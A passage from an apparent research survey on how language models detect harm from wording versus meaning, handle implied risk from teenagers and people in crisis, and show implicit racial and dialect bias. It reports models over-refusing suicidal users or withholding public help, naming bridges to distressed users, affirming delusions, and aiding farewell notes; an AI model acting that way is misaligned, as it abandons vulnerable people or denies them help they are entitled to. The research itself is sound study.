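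Sarvam-30B divides each layer's work among many small networks called experts and uses only a few for each token. The experts most associated with harm overlapped substantially between English and the Indian languages in layer 11, but hardly at all in the last layer. A shared harm signal might therefore lead to refusal in one language but get lost in the later layers in another. Kompella and Mahajan found the same loss of overlap in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but that model doesn't reason before answering, so their account of refusal developing as a model writes is based only on Sarvam-30B.

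### Whether a probe detects harm or words

All these harm directions are simple probes, so they may be responding to wording rather than harm. On data like the training data, classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes Wang and colleagues tested. With Qwen2.5 72B, a probe that scored over 99% on such data detected only 36% of AdvBench requests when its harmful training examples came from one test set, and 7% when they came from another. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that most probes similarly wrongly classified talk of strategy in a game as real harmful intent.

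In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) made the comparison harder by using 450 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request that were similar in topic and form. Language models generated the candidate pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them by hand and kept only those that met his criteria. He measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows results for the main set of 70 pairs.

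| Detector | Ordinary test data | Same-topic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes in five models, ordinary training data | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Text-only classifiers, ordinary training data | 0.976–0.987 | 0.535–0.567 |
| Activation probes in three models, trained on pairs | | 0.980–0.995 |
| Text-only classifiers, trained on pairs | | 0.908–0.955 |

In the first two rows, the activation probes lost much of their accuracy, so part of what they had learned was topic or wording. But they did much better than classifiers that saw only the text, so they had learned something else as well. Within a pair, they gave the harmful request the higher score 83% to 93% of the time. However, they classified requests poorly at thresholds set on the ordinary data, catching at least 94% of the harmful ones but also flagging 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

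Training on the pairs nearly solved the problem, so the activations contained the distinction, but that distinction may still depend on wording. The text-only classifiers did almost as well after the same training, so the pairs must still have contained verbal clues. Schwarz found that activations added no clear benefit once those clues were available.

### Whether the model uses the signal

A probe can detect information that plays no part in a model's decisions. In Sarvam, for example, Kompella and Mahajan's refusal direction distinguished refusals from answers, but steering along it produced at most one refusal in five attempts. Klerings and colleagues used harm probes to argue that models still detect harm in unfamiliar grammar, but they didn't test whether the signal they found affected the answer.

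Steering the harm direction is better evidence that the model uses it, but steering alters the model's activity artificially. It shows that a strong enough signal can cause refusal or change a model's judgement, but not that ordinary differences in the signal explain which requests the model refuses. Activation patching could test that by copying the signal, at its natural strength, between a harmful request and a closely matched harmless one.

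The internal signal that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests doesn't depend entirely on safety training. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, separated the two using the activations of base models. *harmfulness directions in olmo* found that harm directions from late in Olmo 3 7B's pretraining could steer the finished model modestly, while directions from post-training steered it much more effectively. Post-training may therefore strengthen a distinction the model already learned in pretraining, or connect it more firmly to refusal.

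All these experiments used open models, because outside researchers can't inspect the activations of commercial ones. Most of the models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and none had more than 72 billion. Larger models might represent harm more clearly, or recognise it by reasoning as they answer, but they still might not refuse.

### What would count as a harm signal independent of wording

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) describe data that would make a much better test. They found that in many public safety datasets, a probe can predict the label from the words alone. They built pairs of harmful and harmless requests that share as many words as possible, such as a question about printing passable twenty-pound notes and one about printing stage money. When a word kept appearing only in harmful requests, they used it in harmless requests in later pairs. They also placed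 both requests in a pair inside the same jailbreak, so that a probe couldn't predict the label from the jailbreak's wording.

In a study of 20 base models from five families, probes were trained on up to a million labelled examples. Probe error (1 − AUROC) fell steadily as models grew, both on harmful requests and on the other tasks. When the task was to judge whether statements were true, error fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 in the largest. These results are promising evidence that larger models represent such distinctions in a form that doesn't depend on single words. But a probe trained on a million examples can learn to extract a distinction that the model itself never uses. Base models also haven't been trained to refuse, so the results don't explain trained refusals.

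A convincing test would fix the harm direction in advance, using requests in which alarming wording and actual harm vary independently. On new kinds of harm, calm requests with harmful outcomes should then score higher on that direction than alarming requests with harmless outcomes, by a margin that no text-only classifier could match. The calm requests would have to include some that the model answers. Copying the natural signal from a harmful request into its harmless twin should also make the model judge the twin as more harmful, and removing the signal from the harmful request should make the model judge that request as less harmful. No study described here has carried out all of these steps. In the best-supported cases of models recognising harm and answering anyway, the requests probably still contained much of the alarming wording, which the models could have recognised instead.

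## Ordinary requests from teenagers and people in crisis

A request can be hazardous because of who makes it. A list of recent thrillers is fine for most adults but may be unsuitable for a thirteen-year-old. A question about a city's tall bridges usually comes from a tourist, and occasionally from someone thinking about suicide. Neither request contains alarming words, even though nobody has disguised it. To detect the hazard, a model has to consider the request together with information about the person asking.

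*MENTOR* (Shan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested fourteen models on 3,000 queries from education, finance and management. None of the queries directly asked for anything harmful, but a domain expert could explain the danger in each, for example by pointing to the user's vulnerability or a likely consequence. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 57.8% of the queries. In one example, a student's question hinted at self-harm, and a small Llama model missed the hint and answered the practical part. The set also includes users who hide a bad aim behind professional jargon, so the average isn't specific to vulnerable users. Every query carries a risk, so a model could score very well by refusing them all.

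### Films for a teenager

In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026) added a line to each request stating that the user was a teen, much as a chat product might supply stored information about its users. Forty-three of the requests, such as what to buy for a cocktail, concerned alcohol, e-cigarettes, sex and similar subjects. The other 75 asked for films or series to watch. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the six models in the study, also judged whether each answer suited a teenager. The table shows the share of unsuitable answers, including answers to film requests with one word changed.

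| Model | Requests about alcohol, sex etc. | Plain film requests | Film requests with "explicit" | Film requests with "naughty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 80.0% | 46.7% | 22.7% |
| Gemma-12B | 11.6% | 85.3% | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.7% | 58.7% | 16.0% | 20.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6% | 60.0% | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 60.5% | 94.7% | 74.7% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.6% | 33.3% | 90.7% | 93.3% |

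Every model did worse on the plain film requests than on the requests about alcohol and sex, by 14.7 to 80.0 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest gap, the only one that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09).

The two kinds of request aren't equally easy to get right. The judge had instructions to fail any answer that recommended even one title rated R or TV-MA, the American ratings for adult material. If a model lists ten titles and each has a 15% chance of an adult rating, it will fail about 80% of the time. With the cocktail, the model can pass by refusing, because the judge counted every refusal as appropriate. The percentages also overstate the harm, since American cinemas admit younger teenagers to R-rated films with a parent, and many parents would let a sixteen-year-old watch some of the titles that counted as failures.

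Misra and colleagues didn't send the same film requests without the line about age, so we can't tell how much that line affected the answers. Some of the published answers do take the user's age into account. Gemini 3 Flash recommended four series as ones that many teens enjoy, while warning that three of them were mature or adult. The model seems to have applied a laxer standard than the judge's rather than missed an unlabelled hazard.

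### Adding one word

The alcohol and film requests differ in many ways, so Misra and colleagues also made more closely matched pairs. They replaced one phrase in each of the 75 film requests, turning an "engaging" series into an "explicit" or "naughty" one, and left the teenage user unchanged. Unsuitable answers became less common in five of the six models, by up to 57.3 percentage points. In Gemini 3 Flash they became more common, by 57.3 points with "explicit" and 60.0 with "naughty". With a third word, "vulgar", all 75 of Gemini's answers were unsuitable.

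Seventy-five pairs are enough to establish the larger effects. In Qwen3.5-27B, "naughty" turned 46 unsuitable answers into suitable ones and did the reverse only three times. In Claude Haiku 4.5, "explicit" improved 23 answers and worsened 12, a difference that could be due to chance with only 75 pairs. The improvement is therefore well established in four of the five models.

The bigger difficulty is that the new word changes what the user wants. An explicit film is unsuitable material, so a model that judged only by meaning would have good reason to become more careful when asked for one. The word makes the request sound more alarming and also makes a literal answer more harmful, so these are not true minimal pairs. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the words may change the request's meaning, and that models may have reacted to how severe the request seemed.

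Most of the improvement came from refusals. Gemma-12B and Qwen3.5-4B went from almost always recommending something to often declining, though they sometimes suggested suitable titles afterwards. Gemini seems to have treated the word as a preference and tried to satisfy it. The models may have understood the word in both cases, even though they reacted in opposite ways.

The starting rates are more revealing than the drop. In one published answer, GPT-5.4-mini declined to recommend explicit films to a teenager and offered *Spider-Man: Into the Spider-Verse* instead. It could evidently pick suitable films for this user, yet 58.7% of its answers to the plain requests contained something unsuitable. The added word may have led the model to consider an age it had already been given. To test whether alarming wording has this effect by itself, we'd need a word that doesn't change what is being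 requested, such as "killer" in "a killer comedy". Zhang and colleagues' experiment with unrelated alarming words makes it plausible that some models would react to that too.

### Where in the network the word acts

Misra and colleagues used activation patching to find out in which layers the added word has its effect. They needed pairs of prompts with equal numbers of tokens, which left 51 pairs, and they ran Gemma-12B and Qwen3.5-4B on both versions of each. They copied the changed word's activations between the two runs, one layer at a time, and had the judge score the answers. In the early layers, the copied activations raised or lowered the rate of unsuitable answers, depending on which version they came from. Copying no longer made any difference by the time it reached the middle layers.

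Misra and colleagues suggest that child-safety behaviour may rely partly on word associations, because earlier research associates early layers with individual words and later ones with broader meaning. The patching result is not enough to show this. In the first few layers, nearly all the information about a word sits at that word's own position, so copying its activations is almost the same as retyping the word. Attention heads then carry the information to other positions, after which changing the original position has little effect. Replacing "French" with "Korean" in a request for a list of films would probably change the list in the same layers and stop changing it at about the same point. The experiment confirms that the word causes the change in behaviour, but a model that responds to the word's meaning would show the same pattern.

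### A question about bridges

Misra and colleagues told their models the relevant fact, but people in crisis often leave the most important fact unsaid. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle such omissions in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, a wider study of chatbots as therapists. A psychiatrist on the team wrote two messages for each of five symptoms. In one message for suicidal thoughts, the user mentions having just lost a job and then asks about tall bridges in a city. The team counted a reply as inappropriate if it named any such bridges.

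The conditions favoured the models, because GPT-4o and several Llama models received a long system prompt drawn from clinical guidelines that included an instruction not to enable suicidal ideation. In some runs, the message also followed part of a real therapy transcript. Models answered the two suicide-related messages appropriately around 80% of the time. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time on a version of the whole test. Moore and colleagues describe replies to the bridge question in which GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model named bridges and the smaller ones did not. Two of five commercial therapy chatbots also named bridges.

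The 80% figure comes from only two messages, which the researchers repeated at different points in the transcripts, so it is weak evidence about implied risk in general. Because they didn't also ask about bridges without mentioning the job, they couldn't measure how much the hint changed the answers.

GPT-4o's reply is interesting for the same reason as Gemini's list of series. The model said it was sorry, suggested contacting a mental health professional and then named the bridges. The referral may have been a response to the earlier therapy transcript, but the model had clearly detected some sign of distress and still completed the task.

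Another of Moore and colleagues' results counts against a simple label theory. Models did worst on delusions, where GPT-4o and the largest Llama responded appropriately only about 45% of the time. One message came from a user who said outright that they were dead, and no model told them they were alive. Moore and colleagues blame sycophancy, the tendency to go along with whatever a user believes. A model with that tendency can fail however plainly the user states the problem.

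### Implied risk in newer models

The bridge question has since become something of a standard test. Rosebud, which makes an AI journaling app, included it among five prompts it sent to 22 models. Koetsier reports in *Fixing AI's massive suicide problem* that most of them listed bridges. But, as with XSTest, developers may have trained later models on such a well-known question.

Broader tests found a similar weakness. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) reports that models were generally reliable when users disclosed a crisis openly but handled indirect or ambiguous signals poorly. In May 2026, the company Mpathic tested six leading models and found that they mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but struggled when risk was subtle or built up over a long conversation (Axios, *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, 2026).

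The largest comparison comes from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants released since May 2024. Obvious failures were much rarer in the newest models. These models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

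Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that the story was about the user, and a few helped with farewell notes. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting" such distress (*Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, 2026). The evaluation also found that models increasingly help and harm in the same reply, urging the user to seek support while supplying what they asked for, though in those replies the model seems to have detected some sign of distress.

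*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether models recognised a crisis and how they acted on it. Clinicians wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which some users stated their distress and others only hinted at it. The clinicians also listed what a good reply to each conversation should contain. Of the 25 models tested, the median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising the crisis, 70.3% for directing the user to help and 46.0% for calming the situation. Even when a model met every criterion for recognition, it missed at least one step towards help 35.3% of the time.

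In a sample of 200 conversations with this third of users, the models still offered some route to human help 94.5% of the time, so the usual fault was advice that was incomplete or too general. The omissions weren't always oversights. Rein and colleagues later showed the models pairs of replies, one of which met a criterion that the model's own reply had failed. For most of the lost marks, the model could pick out the better reply when given the criterion but didn't choose it otherwise. Sometimes it produced an argument for leaving the step out. Training such a model to recognise more crises wouldn't settle the disagreement about how to respond to them.

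One result does look like a response to the wrong signal rather than to the seriousness of the risk. A model in the study sometimes returned no text, which Rein and colleagues attribute to a safety filter. This happened in 34.2% of conversations with an escalating pattern and 0.8% of those about planning suicide.

### When the risk is stated openly

Some chatbots often behave harmfully even when users state the hazard plainly, which suggests that they don't fail mainly because nobody named it. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) simulated 960 conversations with users, some of them teenagers, who disclosed suicidal thoughts or a plan. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4 harmful behaviours per 20-turn conversation and GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1, compared with 12.0 for Grok 4.3 and 15.1 for the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. The companion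 apps were also more likely to glorify or advance self-harm when the user had a plan than when the user had only thoughts of suicide, even though a plan is a clearer warning. GPT-5.4 judged the conversations, and outside experts checked the definitions it used but not its verdicts, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the exact counts.

Some models make the opposite mistake and refuse to talk to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. This is also over-refusal, and it affects people who may have nobody else to talk to. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on more than 3,000 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini refused to engage, or did little more than refer the person elsewhere, for 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the dataset. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 9.5% to 19%. A refusal direction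 computed from unrelated harmful and harmless instructions helped to predict which posts these models would refuse, and removing it made them engage more. The models seem to have treated disclosures partly as harmful requests.

Goel and colleagues also gave models a label for the risk in each post, such as self-harm, in one condition and a clinician-written protocol for responding in another. The labels made models engage more but didn't reliably make their replies safer. The protocol helped these models more, consistently reducing both refusals and risky replies. But most of the posts already expressed distress openly, so a label added little. A label might help far more with a question about bridges, where the hazard is unstated.

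### What developers say they changed

OpenAI first taught ChatGPT to recognise distress better, expanded access to crisis lines and sent some sensitive conversations to safer models. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a change aimed more directly at unlabelled hazards. OpenAI trained its models to interpret a request in light of warning signs earlier in the conversation. It also introduced safety summaries, short temporary notes that carry such signs from one conversation to another.

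In OpenAI's own tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses increased by 50%. When signs of risk were spread over separate conversations, they increased by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant. The company gives no starting rates, so the 50% increase could be from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The method also depends on summarising earlier signs of risk, and there are none when someone opens their first conversation by saying they lost their job and asking about bridges.

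### How much a model should infer

Treating ordinary questions as warning signs also does harm. The guide *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison by the research organisation RAND in which Gemini wouldn't give the number of people who die by suicide in the United States each year. ChatGPT declined to name good online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts, which withholds help from the people the caution was supposed to protect.

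Even an accurate detector will mostly flag people who are not at risk, because few people who ask an ordinary question are. Suppose 100,000 people ask about a city's bridges and 20 of them are at risk. A detector that catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 1,000 people who are not at risk, so fewer than 2% of the people it flags will be at risk.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model does next. Let p be the probability that a flagged user is at risk, b the benefit of a careful response to someone who is, and c its cost to someone who isn't. The careful response is worthwhile if

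p · b > (1 − p) · c.

In this example, b has to be more than about 55 times c. Asking how someone is coping after losing a job takes a tourist a few seconds and could matter enormously to someone in danger, so it easily meets that threshold. Withholding public information burdens the tourist more and may achieve little, since the user can look it up elsewhere. Telling another person does more harm still, because it reveals something private and possibly false. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, limited to adults, that can alert someone the user has chosen. It uses trained reviewers as well as automated detection.

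The right response also depends on the setting. Moore and colleagues told the models they tested to act as therapists, and a therapist who hears about a lost job and then a question about bridges should check on the person before answering. A general assistant gets the same question from many more people who are not in distress, so it has less reason to withhold the answer, though it can still check on the person.

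A model that has been told it is talking to a teenager doesn't have to guess the user's age, and the user loses very little if the model leaves adult titles off a list. Guessing is riskier, because a mention of homework could come from a pupil, a parent or a teacher, and a model that treated all three as children would often give adults worse answers.

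## Racial bias when race is not named

Safety training also teaches models to reject racist statements. The hazard is that a model will judge or treat people worse because of their race, which can happen in tasks that never mention prejudice, such as sorting a list of words or choosing whom to interview. A model shows explicit bias when asked directly about a group, and implicit bias when the group is only implied or the question is indirect. If training has mainly taught models to avoid racist-sounding statements, explicit bias should fall while implicit bias remains.

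### The test for people

The distinction comes from psychology, where the most widely used measure of implicit bias is the Implicit Association Test (IAT). Participants sort words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. In one round, flowers and pleasant words share a key, and insects and unpleasant words share the other. In another round, the pairings are swapped. Someone who sorts faster in the first round seems to associate flowers with pleasant things. In the racial version, even people with egalitarian views tend to sort faster when Black people share a key with unpleasant words.

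Psychologists disagree about what this difference in speed means. They have traditionally treated it as evidence of an unconscious attitude that someone can't or won't express. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes growing support for another interpretation, in which people absorb associations from how often things occur together in their surroundings, regardless of what they believe. A biased score may reflect those surroundings more than the person's opinions. This interpretation also suits language models, which learn from how often words occur together in text.

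### Word pairing in language models

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted the test for eight models, and published the final version a year later as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025). Instead of timing the model, they gave it a shuffled list of words and asked it to write one of two group words after each. In a test of gender stereotypes, for example, it had to choose "Julia" or "Ben" for words such as "wedding" and "office". They scored each answer as

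bias = N(a, A) / [N(a, A) + N(a, B)] + N(b, B) / [N(b, A) + N(b, B)] − 1,

where a and b are the group words, A and B are the lists that match the stereotypes of each group, and N(a, A) is the number of words from list A that the model paired with a. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. Suppose a model has eight unpleasant and eight pleasant words to assign. If it pairs "black" with six unpleasant words and two pleasant ones, and "white" with the rest, it scores 6/8 + 6/8 − 1 = 0.5.

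In one published answer, GPT-4 paired "black" with all eight unpleasant words and "white" with all eight pleasant ones. But on an existing test of direct questions about social groups, it chose "not enough info" 98% of the time when the question gave no grounds for an answer. The table shows some of Bai and colleagues' scores from the larger of their two rounds of testing.

| Stereotype | Mean of eight models | GPT-4 |
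|---|---|---|
| Dark skin with unpleasant words | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| "Black" with unpleasant words | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Disability with unpleasant words | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| "Black" with guilt | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| "Black" with weapons | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Women with family, men with careers | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Women with humanities, men with science | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| African American surnames with unpleasant words | −0.03 | 0.00 |

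Larger models generally scored higher. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models retain more of the associations that training was supposed to remove. A simpler possibility is that small models do the task badly, since a model that pairs words nearly at random will score close to zero.

We also can't use these scores to judge whether models are more biased than people, because the human test measures reaction times and the model test measures the choices themselves. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) make a fairer comparison in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, using the words that people and models each produce in free association. They found that the two groups' biases matched in some respects and differed in others.

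### From pairing words to making decisions

Pairing "horrible" with "black" on request harms nobody directly. The prompt has no option for saying that neither word fits, so a stereotyped answer may show only that the model knows the stereotype. Bai and colleagues accept that a model with no such associations might be worse at recognising stereotypes. Researchers also dispute whether implicit bias predicts behaviour in either people or models.

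Bai and colleagues therefore wrote a second test in which models made decisions about people. In one version, a model wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. GPT-4 more often recommended the Black candidate for the secretarial post. Across the eight models, decisions were biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, but less strongly than in word pairing.

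Models refused about 20% of the decision prompts and none of the word-pairing prompts. Decisions involving guilt and weapons led to the most refusals, which fits the idea that models react to subjects that sound sensitive. But many of the prompts they answered named the candidates' race outright without giving any sign that the question was about prejudice.

To connect the two tests, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do them one after the other. Each one-point rise in its word-pairing score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But GPT-4 did both tasks in response to a single prompt, and the decisions used the same themes as the word lists. The first answer could therefore have influenced the second, which weakens the evidence. GPT-4 was also less biased when it judged one person at a time, saying yes to women studying science 91% of the time and to women studying humanities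 100% of the time.

Jessica (2024) argued in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, that these results are unsurprising. Fine-tuning leaves associations from pretraining in place for inputs unlike its own examples, much as Wei and colleagues argued for refusals, and removing all these associations would also damage harmless or accurate ones. A proper test of this explanation would compare the same model before and after fine-tuning, which Bai and colleagues didn't do.

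### The same model before and after training

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B's responses to indirect and direct prompts about racial stereotypes involving unpleasantness, guilt and weapons. The study used 9,232 prompts in matched pairs, with the length, word order and content of each pair kept as similar as possible. The indirect prompt gave the model two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and asked it to assign "black" to one and "white" to the other. The direct prompt asked how far the model agreed that black was more related to one and white to the other.

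The table shows how often Llama gave the answer biased against "black". An unbiased model should agree with almost none of the direct statements, but it should assign the negative word to "black" about half the time, because that task requires a choice.

| Prompt | Unbiased result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0% | 49.6% | 8.13% |
| Word pairing | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |
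| Word pairing, with an instruction to treat the words as colours | 50% | | 93.6% |
| Word pairing, with names such as DeShawn and Jake | 50% | | 38.5% |

Training nearly eliminated explicit bias but made the word pairings much more one-sided. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a kind of colour-blindness, in which the trained model no longer treats "black" and "white" as races when the context is ambiguous, so its safety training doesn't take effect.

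However, the training that turned the base model into Llama 3 Instruct also taught it to follow instructions, and that alone could make its pairings more consistent. Suppose a model follows its usual association in a share q of cases and otherwise guesses. It will give the biased answer in q + (1 − q)/2 of cases, so q is about 28% for the base model, which gave 64.1% biased answers, and about 83% for the trained model, which gave 91.4%. Training could have produced that rise by reducing the guessing, without strengthening the association. The base model's 49.6% on direct questions looks like guessing too. But better instruction-following can't explain why the trained model rejected nearly all the direct statements, so that change probably reflects safety training.

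### Whether "black" means a race or a colour to the model

Sun and colleagues used activation patching on the smaller Llama 3 8B to find out how it interprets the two words. They copied the activations for "black" and "white" from the original prompts into a new prompt, which asked whether a placeholder word referred to race or colour. They then measured how much the copied activations changed the probability of each answer, averaged over the layers they came from:

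r = ΔP(colour) − ΔP(race).

A positive score means that the activations made the model favour "colour", and a negative score means that they made it favour "race".

| Source of the activations | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" in word pairing | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| The same words, with an instruction to treat them as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Racially distinctive names in word pairing | −0.038 | −0.345 |
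| "Black" and "white" in direct questions | −0.051 | 0.005 |

The trained model evidently treated the words as colours during word pairing. Its score was almost the same as when the prompt told it to treat them that way, and the pattern across layers was nearly the same in both conditions. The model could still represent race, because names pushed its answer strongly towards race.

The test doesn't establish that training made Llama stop representing race, because the base model's near-zero scores are hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues take them to mean that the base model represented both race and colour. But it also scored only −0.038 for names like DeShawn, which can't be colours. The base model may just be bad at answering the multiple-choice question, in which case the copied activations would hardly affect its answer whatever they represented.

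Sun and colleagues also copied the activations into a prompt that asked the model to describe them in ordinary language, then counted the descriptions about race. After training, the average count fell from about 96 to 25 for word pairing and from about 130 to 52 for direct questions. Training therefore seems to have reduced attention to race in both settings, including the one where bias almost disappeared. The trained model still produced about twice as many racial descriptions for direct questions as for word pairing, as the colour-blindness account predicts.

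### Making the model think of race

If the biased pairings occur because the model doesn't represent race, adding that representation should reduce them. Sun and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B Instruct by recording its activations for the words in "Race: black and white" and inserting them into the word-pairing prompts. The share of biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Inserting the activations in early layers reduced bias the most, while inserting them after layer 18 had little or no effect.

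They then fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous sentence about black and white led to a statement about race. Biased pairings fell to 42.4%, below the neutral 50%. Fine-tuning only the first 20 layers reduced explicit bias from 61.1% to 11.5%. Fine-tuning every layer reduced it to 0.5%, but the model then gave no clear answer in 16.8% of its responses.

The fine-tuning examples taught the model about discrimination as well as the meaning of a word. One target answer stated that Black and white employees often experience workplace policies differently because of corporate bias. A model trained on hundreds of such statements might become less biased because it has learned to talk about discrimination, rather than because it is more aware of race. A fairer test of race awareness would use neutral statements about race, such as census figures.

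The 8B model's high starting level of explicit bias also weakens the proposed explanation that recognising race activates a safety behaviour which suppresses bias. Sun and colleagues tested the explanation in this model, which largely lacked that behaviour even when the question was direct. After its safety training, it still agreed with 61.1% of the direct statements, compared with 8.13% for the 70B model.

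### Whether a colour association is racial bias

A model that reads "black" as a colour may not be showing racial bias. Many English expressions that don't concern people use black for gloom, menace or bad luck, and a model that has to choose a colour for "horrible" can rely on those expressions. Telling the 70B model to treat the words purely as colours barely changed its answers, as we'd expect if it was already doing so.

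Sun and colleagues reply that an association counts as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever the speaker intended. This rule is reasonable for deciding whether an answer might offend a reader, but meeting it doesn't show that the model would treat a Black person worse.

Results with names support the colour interpretation. The trained 70B model gave the negative word to the Black name in only 38.5% of pairings, so its remaining bias ran slightly against white names. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, the words "black" and "white" produced an average score of 0.71, while African American and white surnames produced −0.03. But the surnames were a poor signal of race, since Johnson, on the African American list, and Miller, on the white list, are both common among white Americans. Sun and colleagues' first names are a much clearer signal.

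Both explanations predict low bias with names, so tests with names can't distinguish between them. A name like DeShawn can't refer to a colour, so the colour associations disappear. The name also makes race obvious, so a safety behaviour that responds to race should take effect. The steering experiment can't distinguish between the explanations either, because replacing a colour meaning with a racial one would weaken ordinary colour associations even if the model had no safety behaviour to activate.

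The objection doesn't apply to every test of implicit bias. "Julia" and "Ben" are both names of people, and GPT-4 still scored 0.76 for pairing women with family and men with careers. In the decision tests, "Black" clearly refers to a job candidate's race, not a colour. *Aligned but Blind* is therefore better evidence about how Llama interprets an ambiguous word than about how it treats Black people.

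### Judging people by their dialect

Dialect can signal race without naming it and without using an ambiguous word. The best-known study, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), compared tweets in African American English with tweets in Standard American English. It adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners hear recordings in different dialects and describe the speakers. The researchers gave the models tweets instead of recordings and measured the probability each model assigned to different adjectives for the tweet's author.

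The models attached more negative adjectives, such as "dirty" and "lazy", to writers who used African American English. The bias also affected predictions about employability and crime. Using larger models or training them on human feedback did little to reduce it and sometimes made it worse. The models in that study are now old, but newer ones still show the pattern.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model on 2,019 tweets in African American English. Crowd workers had rewritten each tweet in standard English, keeping its meaning. The models rated both versions from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, rudeness and laziness. The researchers measured the gap with Cohen's d, the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of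 those differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

When the models rated each tweet separately, they favoured the standard English version on nearly every trait. Most effects were small to moderate. The gap was between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulateness and below 0.2 for determination. Showing both versions together increased the bias, and DeepSeek's average effect grew by about 52%. Bai and colleagues had also found more bias in comparisons than in separate judgements. When two tweets have the same meaning, dialect is one of the few differences a model can base its ratings on.

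Some of these ratings may reflect the style of the tweets more than a judgement of their authors. The prompts asked about the content of each tweet, and crowd workers may have tidied up spelling and slang when they rewrote it. A model might rate any informal tweet as less articulate than a polished version. Informality is a weaker justification for rating a tweet as less intelligent or lazier when the meaning is the same.

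Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. If models show less bias only when something signals that race is involved, naming the dialect should reduce the bias. It did for Llama and DeepSeek when they rated tweets separately, but in side-by-side ratings it widened the gap between dialects for DeepSeek and the GPT model. Hofmann and colleagues had found less bias when the group was explicit. The newer result is evidence against a general rule that naming the group reduces bias, although the name of a dialect may be a weaker signal than a direct question about Black people.

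*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) examined dialect in housing. Ten models associated both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than they did standard American English text with the same meaning. But they sometimes treated Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige in Nigeria than Pidgin, more favourably. Since the two Nigerian varieties imply the same nationality and race, the models must also have been responding to the dialect's social standing.

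Training on human preferences may contribute to the problem. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. These agreed with human preferences about 4% less often for African American English than for mainstream English, and often gave the African American English version a lower score. Training on such scores could teach a model to avoid the dialect.

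That would fit the results in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). After a passage in African American English, all six models in the study assigned a higher probability to a continuation in standard English. When they had to choose between continuations, Phi-4 picked standard English 59.9% of the time, but Gemma-3 matched the dialect 63.4% of the time. The tendency to write standard English may reflect its larger share of the training data, and isn't in itself prejudice.

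### Choosing whom to interview

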